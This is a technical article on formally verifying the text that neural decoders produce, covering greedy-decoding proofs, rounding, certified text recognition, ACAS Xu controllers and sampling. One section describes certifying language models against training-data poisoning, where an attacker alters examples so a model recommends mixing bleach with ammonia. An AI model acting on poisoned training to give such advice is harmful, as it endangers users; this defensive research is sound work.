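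η is hard to compute. Murray's theorem covers only dense networks whose activation functions involve no rounding, such as the ReLU, so it does not apply to softmax attention. His worst-case error bounds are also too large in 16-bit arithmetic to certify even small image classifiers.

Operators can fix the order of the sums instead, but this slows generation. Gond and colleagues measured a fall from 931 to 415 tokens per second when one of eleven requests required a fixed order and the server imposed it on the whole batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% with its own implementation. *LLM-42* reduces the slowdown by generating tokens in the usual way, recomputing them in fixed-size windows and rolling back when the results differ. More than half of its requests finish without a rollback. A fixed order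 makes the output repeatable and gives a verifier one definite computation to follow, but that computation can still differ from real arithmetic, so a proof about exact logits still needs the margin η.

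## When can the decoded text be proved not to change?

Greedy decoding is easiest to verify when every input in the region produces the same text. The verifier runs the decoder at one point in the region and records the text y₁, …, y_T, including the end token. It then tries to prove that every other point gives the same text. This needs no case split, because a token that the verifier has proved constant enters the next step as a known vector.

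The proof is by induction. At step 1 there is no prefix, and the verifier bounds the margins of y₁ over the V − 1 other tokens in the vocabulary. If all the lower bounds are positive, every input in the region starts its text with y₁. Now suppose that every input produces y₁, …, yₜ₋₁. The logits at step t are then F(z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where the prefix is fixed and only z varies, and the verifier bounds the margins of yₜ over the region in the same way. If all the lower bounds are positive, every input produces yₜ as well. If this holds at every step through T, the whole text is constant over the region, and so is its length, because the text includes the end token.

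Suppose again that the tokens are A and B, and that z is between −0.1 and 0.3. The margin of A over B is z + 0.2 at step 1, 1 − 2z at step 2 after the prefix A, and z + 0.5 at step 3 after the prefix AA. The lowest values of these margins are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, all positive, so every input produces AAA. The verifier computes only these three bounds and doesn't need to check the other seven three-token texts.

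In general, the proof takes one bound computation per step, with V − 1 margins each. A text of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about ten million margins, and the number grows in proportion to the length of the text. One propagation over the complete text can bound the margins at all positions, because the verifier has the whole text in advance and the logits at a position in a causal transformer depend only on the tokens before it. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) uses the same induction to check a drafted text at a single input. One pass compares each drafted token with the argmax. In exact arithmetic, everything before the first disagreement is what step-by-step decoding would have produced.

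Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, apply the argument to rounding. They compare two greedy runs of one model on the same prompt under different serving conditions, such as different batch sizes. If, at every step t, no logit differs by more than εₜ between the runs and the gap between the two leading logits exceeds 2εₜ, both runs produce the same tokens. This required gap does not grow with the length of the text. For methods that compare sums of L log-probabilities, such as beam search, Kasa and colleagues require a gap of more than 2Lε, because the errors in the terms can add up.

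### Every certificate depends on the earlier ones

Suppose the margin at step 1 of the example is z instead of z + 0.2, so the region contains a tie. The bound at step 2 is still 0.4, and it is correct because the decoder always picks A after A. But at z = −0.05 the decoder starts with B, and the verifier has computed no bound for the step after B. If the decoder then picks B again, the claim "the second token is A" is false.

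A certificate for position t holds only if the verifier has certified all earlier positions. If the margins are positive at steps 1 to 9, may be negative at step 10 and are positive from step 11 to step 50, the verifier has proved only that the first nine tokens cannot change. To certify later tokens, it would have to follow several prefixes, as *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) does by tracking every possible partial response.

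For each step t, let rₜ be the largest distance from the centre up to which the margins stay positive, with the prefix fixed. The text is constant up to the smallest rₜ, so the weakest step determines how large the region can be. If there is no exact tie at the centre, the smallest rₜ is positive, because each logit is continuous in z for a fixed prefix. Bounds that tighten as the region shrinks will therefore eventually prove that the text is constant on a small enough region. The same continuity argument works for image decoders.

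A longer text is more likely to include a step where the two leading logits are close. In the batching measurements by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, they were less than 0.05 apart at 4.3% of steps. If such steps occurred independently, only about 1.2% of 100-token texts would have none. Near-ties probably cluster in some texts, which would raise that share, but most long texts should still have at least one.

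### Proofs for models that read text in images

*STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) certifies that the text stays the same for models that read words in photographs, a task known as scene text recognition. It extends the linear bounds of DeepPoly to three kinds of model. The input region contains every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε. The models are small, with 500,000 to 700,000 parameters, and choose among 42 labels (letters, digits and some symbols), so each position has 41 margins, compared with tens of thousands in a language model.

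**The attention decoder** is the closest of the three to a language model. It uses an LSTM, a recurrent network that at each step takes the previous hidden state, the previous label and a weighted average of image features. The label is encoded as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for that label and zeros elsewhere.

Whether the certificates are valid depends on what the verifier feeds back in place of that label. If it fixes the label once the margins are positive, the induction makes the result sound. If it propagates the softmax output instead, it certifies a different decoder. Shao and colleagues do not say which they do. Their formula feeds back the one-hot vector of the predicted label, but they use the same symbol for that label and for the softmax output. They derive bounds for the softmax and for the products inside the LSTM, but none for the argmax or the one-hot step. Two details suggest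 that they fix the label, but do not prove it. They treat any change of label before the end token as a failure, so a verifier that cannot prove a margin has no reason to continue, and the only softmax in their list of the attention decoder's layers computes attention weights.

Even with the label fixed, the next step is still uncertain because the hidden state depends on the image. The LSTM multiplies pairs of uncertain numbers at every step, and the verifier bounds each product between two planes. It fits each plane to randomly sampled points. Between those points, the plane may be on the wrong side of the function, so the verifier computes the largest violation exactly and shifts the plane by that amount. The shifted planes are sound, but their slack accumulates as the text gets longer.

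Earlier softmax bounds treated each attention weight separately and ignored that the weights add up to 1. Shao and his co-authors get a tighter bound from this constraint. They replace the weight that has the widest interval with 1 minus the sum of the others. If three weights lie in [0.1, 0.2], [0.2, 0.3] and [0.3, 0.9], the third must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. This raised the certified share on every dataset for both models that contain a softmax.

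**The CTC decoder** (for connectionist temporal classification) feeds no labels back. The network splits the image into a row of frames and gives each frame a label or a blank. The decoder then merges repeated labels and deletes the blanks. The frames "c c - a t" and "c - a a t" both give "cat", where the hyphen is a blank. A frame can thus change its label while the text stays the same, and the verifier has to allow for this:

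1. For each frame, it collects the original label and every other label that the bounds cannot exclude.
2. If any frame has more than three candidates, it stops without a certificate.
3. Otherwise it forms every combination with one candidate per frame, applies the merging rule to each, and certifies the image if all of them give the original text.

The limit of three comes from the pigeonhole principle. Keep the other frames as they are and ask which labels a frame can take without altering the text. If the frame is the only source of one letter, it has to keep its label. In all other cases the harmless labels are at most the blank and the labels of the two neighbouring frames, so among four candidates at least one changes the text. (The published proof counts the frame's own label and those of its neighbours, which overlooks the blank, but the limit of three is still correct.)

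Checking frames separately would not be enough. The frames "o - - o" give "oo", and they still do if either blank becomes an o, but if both do, the text becomes "o". With a limit of three candidates per frame, 21 frames, the longest output among these models, would allow about ten billion combinations, compared with up to 42²¹ without the limit. In practice the LSTM's bounds loosen from frame to frame, so either a late frame exceeds the limit or only a few dozen combinations remain. Checking them takes little compute because no label affects another frame's logits, so the verifier only has to compare strings.

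**The Vision Transformer** predicts all labels in parallel in one pass. No label depends on an earlier one, so a certificate for the seventh character holds whether or not the first six are certified. Certifying the full text still requires a positive margin at every position up to the end token.

The table gives the percentage of images certified among the first 200 that each model read correctly in each dataset. Each cell lists the values for ε = 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005, in that order, with a fourth value for ε = 0.01 for the Vision Transformer.

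| Dataset | CTC decoder | Attention decoder | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIIT5K | 98.5 / 76.5 / 48.5 | 91.0 / 68.0 / 39.0 | 97.5 / 75.0 / 57.5 / 24.0 |
| IC13 | 99.5 / 89.5 / 59.0 | 95.0 / 82.0 / 52.0 | 98.5 / 87.0 / 74.5 / 41.5 |
| IC15 | 95.5 / 56.5 / 18.0 | 89.5 / 35.0 / 11.0 | 95.5 / 58.5 / 41.0 / 11.5 |
| SVT | 95.0 / 68.0 / 34.0 | 88.0 / 42.5 / 19.0 | 97.5 / 65.5 / 58.5 / 29.5 |
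| SVTP | 94.5 / 62.5 / 36.5 | 88.5 / 58.0 / 21.5 | 96.0 / 61.5 / 43.0 / 21.5 |
| CUTE | 97.5 / 83.0 / 41.0 | 92.0 / 73.0 / 33.0 | 96.5 / 79.5 / 58.0 / 27.0 |
| Average time per image | 49 s | 92 s | 14 s |

The CTC decoder and the Vision Transformer have similar certified shares up to 0.003, but at 0.005 the Vision Transformer averages 55%, compared with 40% for the CTC decoder and 29% for the attention decoder. Some of this difference may reflect the models' actual robustness, since the certified share depends on both robustness and the tightness of the bounds. But the effect of word length suggests that the bounds matter a good deal. For both LSTM models, the certified share drops sharply once words are longer than nine characters, and the attention decoder, which has two LSTMs in a row, performs poorly from eleven characters on. The Vision Transformer's share falls less because a longer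 word adds no depth to its computation.

A transformer language model with a proved prefix resembles the Vision Transformer in this respect. Its earlier tokens are known exactly, and the uncertainty from the prompt or the latent vector passes through the same number of layers at token 200 as at token 2, whereas in an LSTM it would pass through 200 steps by token 200. The fixed number of layers should slow the loss of precision but won't stop it, because the bounds on attention still loosen as positions are added.

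Depth remains a problem for transformers too. On IIIT5K at ε = 0.005, the Vision Transformer's certified share was 57.0% with four layers, 57.5% with five and 45.0% with six. The pretrained versions of the model and LSTM models with more than one layer in the sequence stage were too large to certify. The networks in the table were also trained adversarially, which makes certification easier but lowers accuracy somewhat.

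### Counting votes against poisoned training data

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, face the same dependence on the prefix under a different attack, in which the prompt is fixed and the attacker alters training examples. Their defence splits the training data into disjoint parts, trains one model on each part and has the models vote on every token. An altered example can corrupt only the model trained on it, so k altered examples change at most k votes. A token that leads by at least 2k + 1 votes therefore stays in the lead.

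The guarantee comes from counting votes, not from propagating bounds through a network, and it covers the ensemble but none of its members. The treatment of sequences does carry over to bound propagation. Ghitu and Wicker call it unsound to certify each token of a text separately with the existing voting method, because the certificate for token i assumes that the attacker has not changed any earlier token.

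Their rule assigns a sequence the smallest radius among its tokens. A token's radius is the number of altered examples an attacker needs to change it, given the tokens before it. If four tokens have radii 6, 9, 2 and 7, an attacker with one altered example cannot change any of them. An attacker with three cannot change the first two tokens but may change the third. The fourth token's radius would then no longer apply, because it assumes the original third token.

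Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two properties that a certificate can guarantee. **Stability** means that no token changes, while **validity** means that the attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful text. In one of their examples, a model gives safe advice on cleaning a surface, starting with "You", while a poisoned model starts with "To" and recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. The harmless change from "You" to "To" already violates stability, but validity is violated only if the attacker can make the model give the dangerous instruction. Stability is the better property to certify when a single digit matters, as in the quantity of a chemical.

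Their algorithm for validity, Targeted Partition Aggregation, computes the fewest votes an attacker must move to make a chosen token win. The most efficient attack takes votes from the leading token until it is level with the second, then from both until they are level with the third, and so on, giving each vote to the target. Suppose token A has 11 votes, B has 6 and the harmful token has 3. Moving three votes from A to B puts B ahead, 9 to 8, so stability holds against two altered examples. The harmful token needs five more votes to take the lead, since four only bring it level with A.

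For a harmful phrase, they repeat the calculation at each position with the earlier words of the phrase as the prefix, and again take the minimum. Taking the minimum is cautious, because an attacker who wants the whole phrase has to force every token, so a single position that exceeds the attacker's budget is enough to block it. The certificate covers only the phrase as written, so a different wording of the same dangerous advice needs its own check.

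The experiments used ensembles of 20 models, which Ghitu and Wicker trained on human preferences between helpful and harmless answers. They report the horizon, the average number of tokens certified from the start of the answer. These are the values for OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters:

| Altered training examples | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, plain vote | 6.14 | 2.82 | 1.44 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
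| Stability, vote with run-off | 8.09 | 6.55 | 3.65 | 1.89 | 0.80 |
| Validity | 20.78 | 19.67 | 19.34 | 14.69 | 9.21 |

The stability horizon of eight tokens that Ghitu and Wicker highlight in their summary holds against one altered example, and only with a run-off between the two leading tokens. The two other models they tested, with about two and four billion parameters, reached 8.31 and 7.96 tokens under the same conditions. With nine altered examples, the average certified prefix is about one token for all three models. The validity horizons are longer, but the test assumed that the model had already produced the earlier tokens of the harmful answer.

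Inference is slow because every model has to vote. In a separate experiment on agents that call software tools, an ensemble of 500 models took 150 seconds on one GPU to produce a response, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. At least half of the ensemble's tool calls were certified against an attacker who alters just under 0.5% of the 50,000 training examples to trigger a different valid call.

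### When constant text is the wrong thing to prove

If the decoder produces the same text for every latent vector in a region, running the classifier once on that text gives the label for the whole region, and no bounds on the classifier are needed. But proving that every text is polite does not require the texts to be identical. A decoder that writes "thanks a lot" at one end of the region and "many thanks" at the other fails the test for invariance even though both texts are polite.

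A paraphrase decoder is meant to turn nearby latent vectors into different wordings of the same content. The claim that its text is constant is therefore false on any region of useful size, and tighter bounds cannot prove it. The claim becomes true if the region is shrunk until only one text is left, but the proof then applies to only one sentence. Covering the original region takes at least one such proof for each wording the decoder produces there.

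Invariance is also easiest to prove for text with little content. When Ghitu and Wicker had their models vote on five-token phrases, phrases later in an answer were more robust than early ones. They found that the models tended to settle on stock refusals, which nearly all of them voted for.

An earlier verifier checked a property that can hold even when the text changes. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested whether a small change to an image could make a captioning model write a longer caption than the correct one. Each image contained one to three handwritten digits, which the caption listed. When each pixel could change by up to 0.25, an attack turned the caption "0 7 4" into "0 1 4 3". This violated the property because it added a digit; misreading the 7 alone would not have. Wang and colleagues encoded each greedy choice with binary variables and fed the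 chosen token's embedding into the next step, so their proofs cover every caption the model can produce from the allowed images. With 30 minutes per image, the solver proved the length limit for small pixel changes. It often ran out of time on larger changes, even though the captions were only a few tokens long and the decoder had a 32-number hidden state.

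## How many texts can one input region produce, and can the cases be merged?

When the verifier cannot prove a positive margin at some step, it has to continue from each candidate token separately. If step t never leaves more than kₜ candidates, at most k₁·k₂·…·k_T sequences are possible after T steps. With two candidates at each of 20 steps, this limit is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences. Following them all takes 1,048,575 bound computations, one for each prefix of 0 to 19 tokens.

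### Why many of these sequences may be impossible

The product is only an upper limit, because a single latent vector produces the whole sequence. Suppose z is one number, and step t picks B if z is above a threshold cₜ and A otherwise. If the thresholds do not depend on the prefix, 20 of them cut the region into at most 21 pieces. All inputs in a piece give the same text, so the decoder can produce at most 21 texts.

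The limit rises quickly with the dimension of the latent. Twenty straight lines divide a plane into at most 211 pieces. In d dimensions, T flat boundaries make at most C(T, 0) + C(T, 1) + … + C(T, d) pieces, where C(T, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the T boundaries. With 20 boundaries, this sum reaches 2²⁰ at d = 20. Real latent vectors usually have hundreds of dimensions, so for texts of ordinary length this limit alone does not reduce the number of possible texts.

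A verifier can discard impossible sequences only if it keeps the constraint that each token choice places on z. For example, if the decoder picks A at step 1 only when z is below 0.1, and B at step 2 only when z is above 0.2, then no z produces the prefix AB and the verifier can drop it. If the verifier propagates the original region again at every step, both tokens remain candidates each time and it checks all million sequences. In a transformer, the verifier can only enclose these constraints loosely, so some impossible prefixes remain.

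### A decoder that spells binary digits

In other decoders, the number of texts does grow exponentially. Suppose a decoder writes the binary digits of z, where z lies in [0, 1), starting with the first digit after the point. Let s be the value of the prefix read as a binary fraction, so s = 0 before the first step and s = 0.5 for the prefix 10. At step t, the token 1 has logit z and the token 0 has logit s + 2⁻ᵗ. Ties go to 1.

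For z = 0.6, the first threshold is 0.5, so the decoder writes 1. The second is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the decoder writes 0. The third is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, so it writes 0 again. The table gives the thresholds and the resulting text for every z.

| Range of z | Threshold at step 1 | Threshold at step 2 | Threshold at step 3 | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.125) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 000 |
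| [0.125, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 001 |
| [0.25, 0.375) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 010 |
| [0.375, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 011 |
| [0.5, 0.625) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 100 |
| [0.625, 0.75) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 101 |
| [0.75, 0.875) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 110 |
| [0.875, 1) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 111 |

After T steps, a one-dimensional region has produced 2ᵀ texts, each on an interval of width 2⁻ᵀ. Yet the margin of 1 over 0 is z − s − 2⁻ᵗ, which has slope 1 in z at every step and for every prefix. A bound on how fast the logits change with the input therefore does not limit the number of texts. The number grows because of feedback, since each chosen digit moves the next threshold into the part of the region that is still undecided.

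Shrinking the region helps little, because an interval of width 0.001 still contains about 1,050 different 20-digit texts, and each further digit doubles that number.

The precision of z limits the number of possible texts. If the computer stores z in 16 bits, there are at most 65,536 inputs and so at most 65,536 texts, however long they are. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) uses the same argument to limit how long a text one input vector can encode. A vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each holds 32,768 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries at most about 17 bits, so the vector can determine roughly 1,931 arbitrary tokens. The corresponding limit on the number of texts is 2³²⁷⁶⁸, far too many to enumerate.

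Kuratov and his co-authors also tested how much of this capacity real language models can use. They froze a model, put one trainable vector in front of a text and adjusted the vector until the model predicted the text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens. The model could guess part of such a passage without the vector, so they repeated the test with words drawn at random from a list of 100,000. The longest text then fell to 792 tokens, but the vector supplied almost as much information, about 4,500 bits compared with 4,900 for books. The limit therefore seems to depend much more on how unpredictable the text is than on its length.

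These experiments set the accuracy threshold at 99% and gave the model the correct prefix at each step, so an error at one step could not affect later ones. *Memory Tokens* (2025) reports that greedy decoding from a trained vector can also reproduce a text word for word without being given the correct prefix. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) suggests that the vectors may work by capturing the model's attention in a brittle way, without storing information that the model can use flexibly. The mechanism does not affect how many texts can be produced. However, a verifier usually works on a small region, and the results don't show how many texts such a region can produce, because the vectors for two different texts may be far apart.

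### Merging the cases

The verifier can replace all the prefixes with one set that contains them, instead of following each one separately. It then needs one propagation per step, so the number of propagations grows linearly with the length of the text. However, the merged set also contains prefixes, and blends of prefixes, that no input produces.

The binary-digit decoder shows how the form of the merged set can make a proof fail. Suppose we want to prove that three digits spell z to within 0.125. Let s be the value spelled so far, and let r = z − s be the remainder. After step 1, s is 0 or 0.5. If the verifier merges these cases into one interval for s, [0, 0.5], and another for z, [0, 1), its range for r is [−0.5, 1). After step 3, that range is [−0.875, 1), while the true range is [0, 0.125), so the proof fails.

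The proof succeeds if the verifier also records r. At step 1, token 0 requires z < 0.5 and leaves r = z. Token 1 requires z ≥ 0.5 and leaves r = z − 0.5. In both cases r lies in [0, 0.5), so this bound still holds after the verifier merges them. At step 2, the decoder writes 0 if r < 0.25; otherwise it writes 1 and subtracts 0.25 from r. Both cases leave r in [0, 0.25). Step 3 halves the range again, which completes the proof. For 20 digits, the verifier handles 40 cases, two per step, although the decoder can write more than a million texts.

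So a large number of texts does not by itself make a proof require a lot of computation. Merging works here because the prefix affects the next step only through the number s, and a linear inequality captures how s depends on z. In a transformer, the prefix affects the next step through the embeddings of all its tokens and the keys and values that every layer computes from them. No single number summarises these effects, and a proof about the meaning of the text needs more information than a proof about the size of a remainder.

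### The wrapping effect

Errors from merging compound. A merged set that is too large gives wider ranges for the next logits, which leaves more candidate tokens, and the set at the next position must contain their embeddings too.

Control engineers have long dealt with the same problem in systems that feed their own state back at each step. They call it the wrapping effect, and it can arise even when every step is exact. For example, if a square with sides parallel to the axes is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square that contains the result has sides √2 times as long. If the verifier keeps only the enclosing square each time, the sides grow by this factor at every rotation. After eight rotations, every point is back where it started, but the computed square is 16 times as wide as the true one.

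In *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2022) distinguish this error, which comes from the mismatch in shape between the enclosing set and the true set, from the error of the relaxations inside each step. They reduce the mismatch by adapting the faces of the enclosing polytope to the network's weights. In *ReachLipBnB*, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022) use boxes, but rotate them to align with the directions in which sample trajectories spread most.

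Entesari and Fazlyab also avoid passing an enclosing set from one step to the next, by treating k + 1 steps as a single deep network and bounding its output directly from the initial region. In the example, eight rotations combine into no rotation, so the square does not grow. The method suits their controllers, which are continuous ReLU networks. For a text decoder, unrolling preserves the dependence of later steps on z, but it cannot remove the looseness of convex sets at a tie.

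### Texts that do not line up

Merging is simplest when the texts differ only in which word fills a given position. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) tests this case on a task of deciding whether the first and last words of a sequence are the same. Sequences have three to ten words, and an attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. One interval per coordinate covers all the substitutes at a position, so a single propagation covers every combination. An LSTM trained for this kind of verification reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences, so merged sets can pass through a recurrent network and leave the bounds tight enough to certify its answers. But the example is favourable, because the network had learned to ignore the words that varied and the attacker could not change the length of the sequence.

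The texts a decoder produces for one input region can differ in length and word order. Suppose it writes "thanks a lot" for some inputs and "many thanks" for others, with one token per word and an end token after the last. Merging position by position gives "thanks" or "many", then "a" or "thanks", then "lot" or the end token. These sets allow eight combinations, including "many a lot" and "thanks thanks", but the decoder produces only two of them. Both texts contain "thanks", but this doesn't make the merge more precise because the word is in position 1 in one text and position 2 in the other.

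Inserting one word misaligns everything after it. "I will send the report today" and "I will gladly send the report today" mean nearly the same thing, but they have different words at every position from the third on, so the merged set has to blend "send" with "gladly", "the" with "send" and so on. When one text ends before the other, the verifier must also either keep the finished text separate from the one that is still growing or treat the end token as an ordinary word.

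Once two outputs diverge, their lengths often differ greatly. In Du and colleagues' comparison of 16-bit formats, 24 of the 59 pairs of outputs that differed had different lengths. The mean difference was 34 tokens and the largest was 236. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found differences of up to 9,000 tokens when the same model ran greedily on different hardware configurations. These runs started from the same prompt and diverged only because of rounding.

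A verifier can combine splitting and merging to limit the drawbacks of each. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, did this when training text classifiers to withstand edits such as insertions, deletions and swaps. Their method searches some of the allowed edits and covers the rest with an abstract set. For a decoder, it is natural to follow prefixes separately if they differ in length or order, and to merge them if they differ only by a synonym in the same place.

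### Decoders with a short memory

If the decoder reads only z and the last m tokens, two prefixes with the same last m tokens give the same logits for the same z. The verifier can therefore merge them into one case, and the merge is exact as far as the logits are concerned. It keeps one set for each possible context, containing all the values of z that can lead to that context. A vocabulary V allows at most |V|ᵐ contexts per step. With two tokens, m = 2 and 20 steps, that means at most 80 bound computations instead of more than a million.

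The number of texts may still be exponential, but the verifier no longer has to list them. It loses some precision, because the values of z that lead to one context may form many separate pieces, and the set that encloses them also includes the gaps between them. The verifier must also be able to check the property while storing little information about the text. To prove that no text contains a certain word, it only has to record whether the word has occurred, but if the property depends on a neural classifier that reads the whole text, it has to keep the whole text.

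The number of cases therefore grows because the decoder depends on its full history; discrete tokens alone would not cause this growth. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) calls a language model finite-state if it has only finitely many distinct next-token distributions, and notes that such models are not sufficient for human language.

Technically, every transformer with a limited context window has finite memory. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) treats each possible content of the window as one state. Each step appends a token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ full states. Merging cases with identical contexts saves nothing until the text outgrows the window, because until then the window holds the whole text and different texts have different contexts.

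Most of those states are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of plausible contexts of K tokens as the vocabulary size times bᴷ⁻¹, where b is the number of words that can sensibly follow a given context. If b were 10, there would be about 5 × 10²³ plausible contexts of 20 tokens instead of 10⁹⁴, which is still too many to check one by one. The estimate also describes ordinary language, but a sound verifier may ignore a strange context only after proving that no input in the region leads to it.

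### What aircraft controllers show

Engineers have verified systems in which a neural network repeatedly picks a discrete action that changes the network's next input. The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Once per second, it selects one of five advisories: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks up the advisory in tables of more than two gigabytes. A proposed replacement uses 45 small networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. The previous advisory helps determine which network runs next, much as the last token affects the next one in a decoder.

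Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, follow the aircraft forward from the moment when the drone detects the other aircraft. A case consists of a box of possible positions and headings together with one current advisory. Each second, the verifier does the following:

1. It computes a box that contains every position the aircraft can reach under the current advisory.
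2. It propagates the old box through the network and collects the advisories that the bounds cannot exclude.
3. It creates one new case for each of these advisories.
4. If there are more than five cases, it takes the two closest boxes with the same advisory and replaces them by the smallest box that contains both. It repeats this until five cases remain.

Without the last step, five advisories over 20 seconds could lead to 5²⁰ cases, or about 95 trillion. With it, the amount of computation grows linearly with time. To avoid blending two discrete actions, the verifier never merges cases with different advisories, so the limit must be at least five.

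Merging makes the boxes larger, so Clavière and colleagues start with small ones. They cut the initial positions and headings into 198,764 boxes, with both speeds fixed. When the proof failed for a box, they cut that box into eight and tried again, at most twice. The run took about 12 days on 24 processor cores and proved the system safe for 90.3% of the initial states. For the other 9.7%, the system may be unsafe, or the bounds may be too loose to prove it safe.

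Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, work backwards from the collision. They also change the controller so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. The advisory is then constant within each grid cell, so the verifier runs the network once per cell and doesn't compute bounds on its layers. Starting from a set of collision states, the verifier computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and runs the network on every cell that this earlier set touches. It keeps the set whole if all the cells give the advisory that leads to the collision, and otherwise splits the set and continues with only the cells that do. It stops when no earlier states remain or when it reaches a state in which the aircraft are still out of range of each other.

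For the full range of speeds, Bak and Tran divided the collision states into 1,267,200 parts. Within a minute, their search found collisions that also occur with the original, unrounded controller. In one, the drone was already moving out of the other aircraft's path when the system turned it back. They then restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved the rounded controller safe at those speeds.

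| | Clavière and colleagues | Bak and Tran, restricted speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | forward from detection | backward from collision |
| Controller | original networks | networks with rounded inputs |
| Speeds | both fixed | drone 1,000–1,200 ft/s, other aircraft 0–1,200 ft/s |
| Horizon | 20 seconds | until no earlier state remains |
| Initial cases | 198,764 | 3.7 million |
| Time | about 12 days on 24 cores | about 32 minutes on 128 virtual processors |
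| Result | 90.3% of initial states proved safe | all proved safe |

The faster method proves less about the original system. A proof for the rounded controller does not apply to the unrounded one. Bak and Tran also check for collisions only once per second, whereas Clavière and colleagues cover the time in between as well. Both studies assume that the other aircraft keeps flying straight.

A verifier can also merge cases by using a finite graph. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, study a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. They divide the aircraft's possible positions and headings into cells and compute which cells can follow each cell. All histories that end in the same cell count as one, like prefixes with the same last m tokens. The verifier follows the transitions between cells until it finds no new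 ones, so the analysis covers runs of any length. They also report that, with earlier methods, the region a verifier can prove safe shrinks when the controller acts more often, even though acting more often usually improves steering. This happens because the controller takes more steps in the same time, and each step adds error to the analysis.

These systems are easier to analyse than a text decoder because their state is small and fixed in size. Five numbers describe the position, heading and speeds of two aircraft however long the flight lasts, whereas a text decoder's state grows with every token. Clavière and colleagues fixed the speeds, so only three numbers varied. Halving a box along three axes gives eight smaller boxes, while halving it along all 768 axes of a GPT-2 small embedding gives 2⁷⁶⁸. Rounding the input to a grid would turn the latent region into a finite list of vectors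 to decode, but with 768 axes the list would be too long.

Physical motion also keeps the cases close together. After one second, a strong left turn and a strong right turn give the drone headings only six degrees apart, and a left turn followed by a right turn leads to nearly the same place as the reverse. Boxes from different histories therefore overlap or lie side by side, and a box that contains two of them adds little empty space. In text, however, two tokens may have embeddings that are far apart, and swapping two words can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

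A backward search needs a compact description of what counts as unsafe. For a collision, the unsafe set is a circle with a radius of 500 feet, which Bak and Tran cover with four squares. Although going back one step in text only requires deleting the last token, the search would have to start from all rude texts, which nobody can describe with a few inequalities.

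## Does sampling make verification harder or easier?

Greedy decoding produces one text per input, so the verifier has to prove that this text is safe for every input in the region. A decoder that samples instead assigns a probability to every text, so the verifier can check either whether an unsafe text is possible or how probable it is. The first check is uninformative with plain sampling, because almost every text is possible. The probability of an unsafe text is easier to work with, since it changes continuously with the input.

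"Unsafe" here means that an oracle rejects the text. An oracle is a fixed, deterministic check on a finished text, such as a search for banned words or a trained classifier.

### Almost every text is possible

The exponential of any logit is positive, so, as Nair (2025) points out in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, the softmax never outputs an exact zero. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so it is positive too, and every input can produce every text up to the length limit. If the oracle rejects even one of these texts, the claim that the region produces no unsafe text is false, and one can tell without looking at the network. (Rounding makes a small exception: in 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential becomes zero for a logit more than about 104 below the highest.)

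Training can make a harmful answer very improbable, but its probability is rarely exactly zero (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, 2026). Good greedy output doesn't show that the remaining probability is small. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) examined a small GPT-2 model that plans the manufacturing steps for machine parts. One version gave the correct plan for every part in the test set under greedy decoding, yet put more than 9% of its probability on plans that greedy decoding never selects.

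### Top-k and nucleus sampling

Many decoders drop improbable tokens before they sample. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Some texts then have probability zero, so it again makes sense to claim that no unsafe text is possible.

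However, the choice of which tokens to keep is discontinuous, like the argmax. In the earlier two-token decoder, z lies between −0.1 and 0.3 and A has probability 1/(1 + exp(−z)). With a nucleus threshold of 0.55, neither token reaches the threshold alone while z is below about 0.2, so the decoder keeps both. Above that point A reaches it alone, so the decoder drops B and the probability of A jumps from 0.55 to 1.

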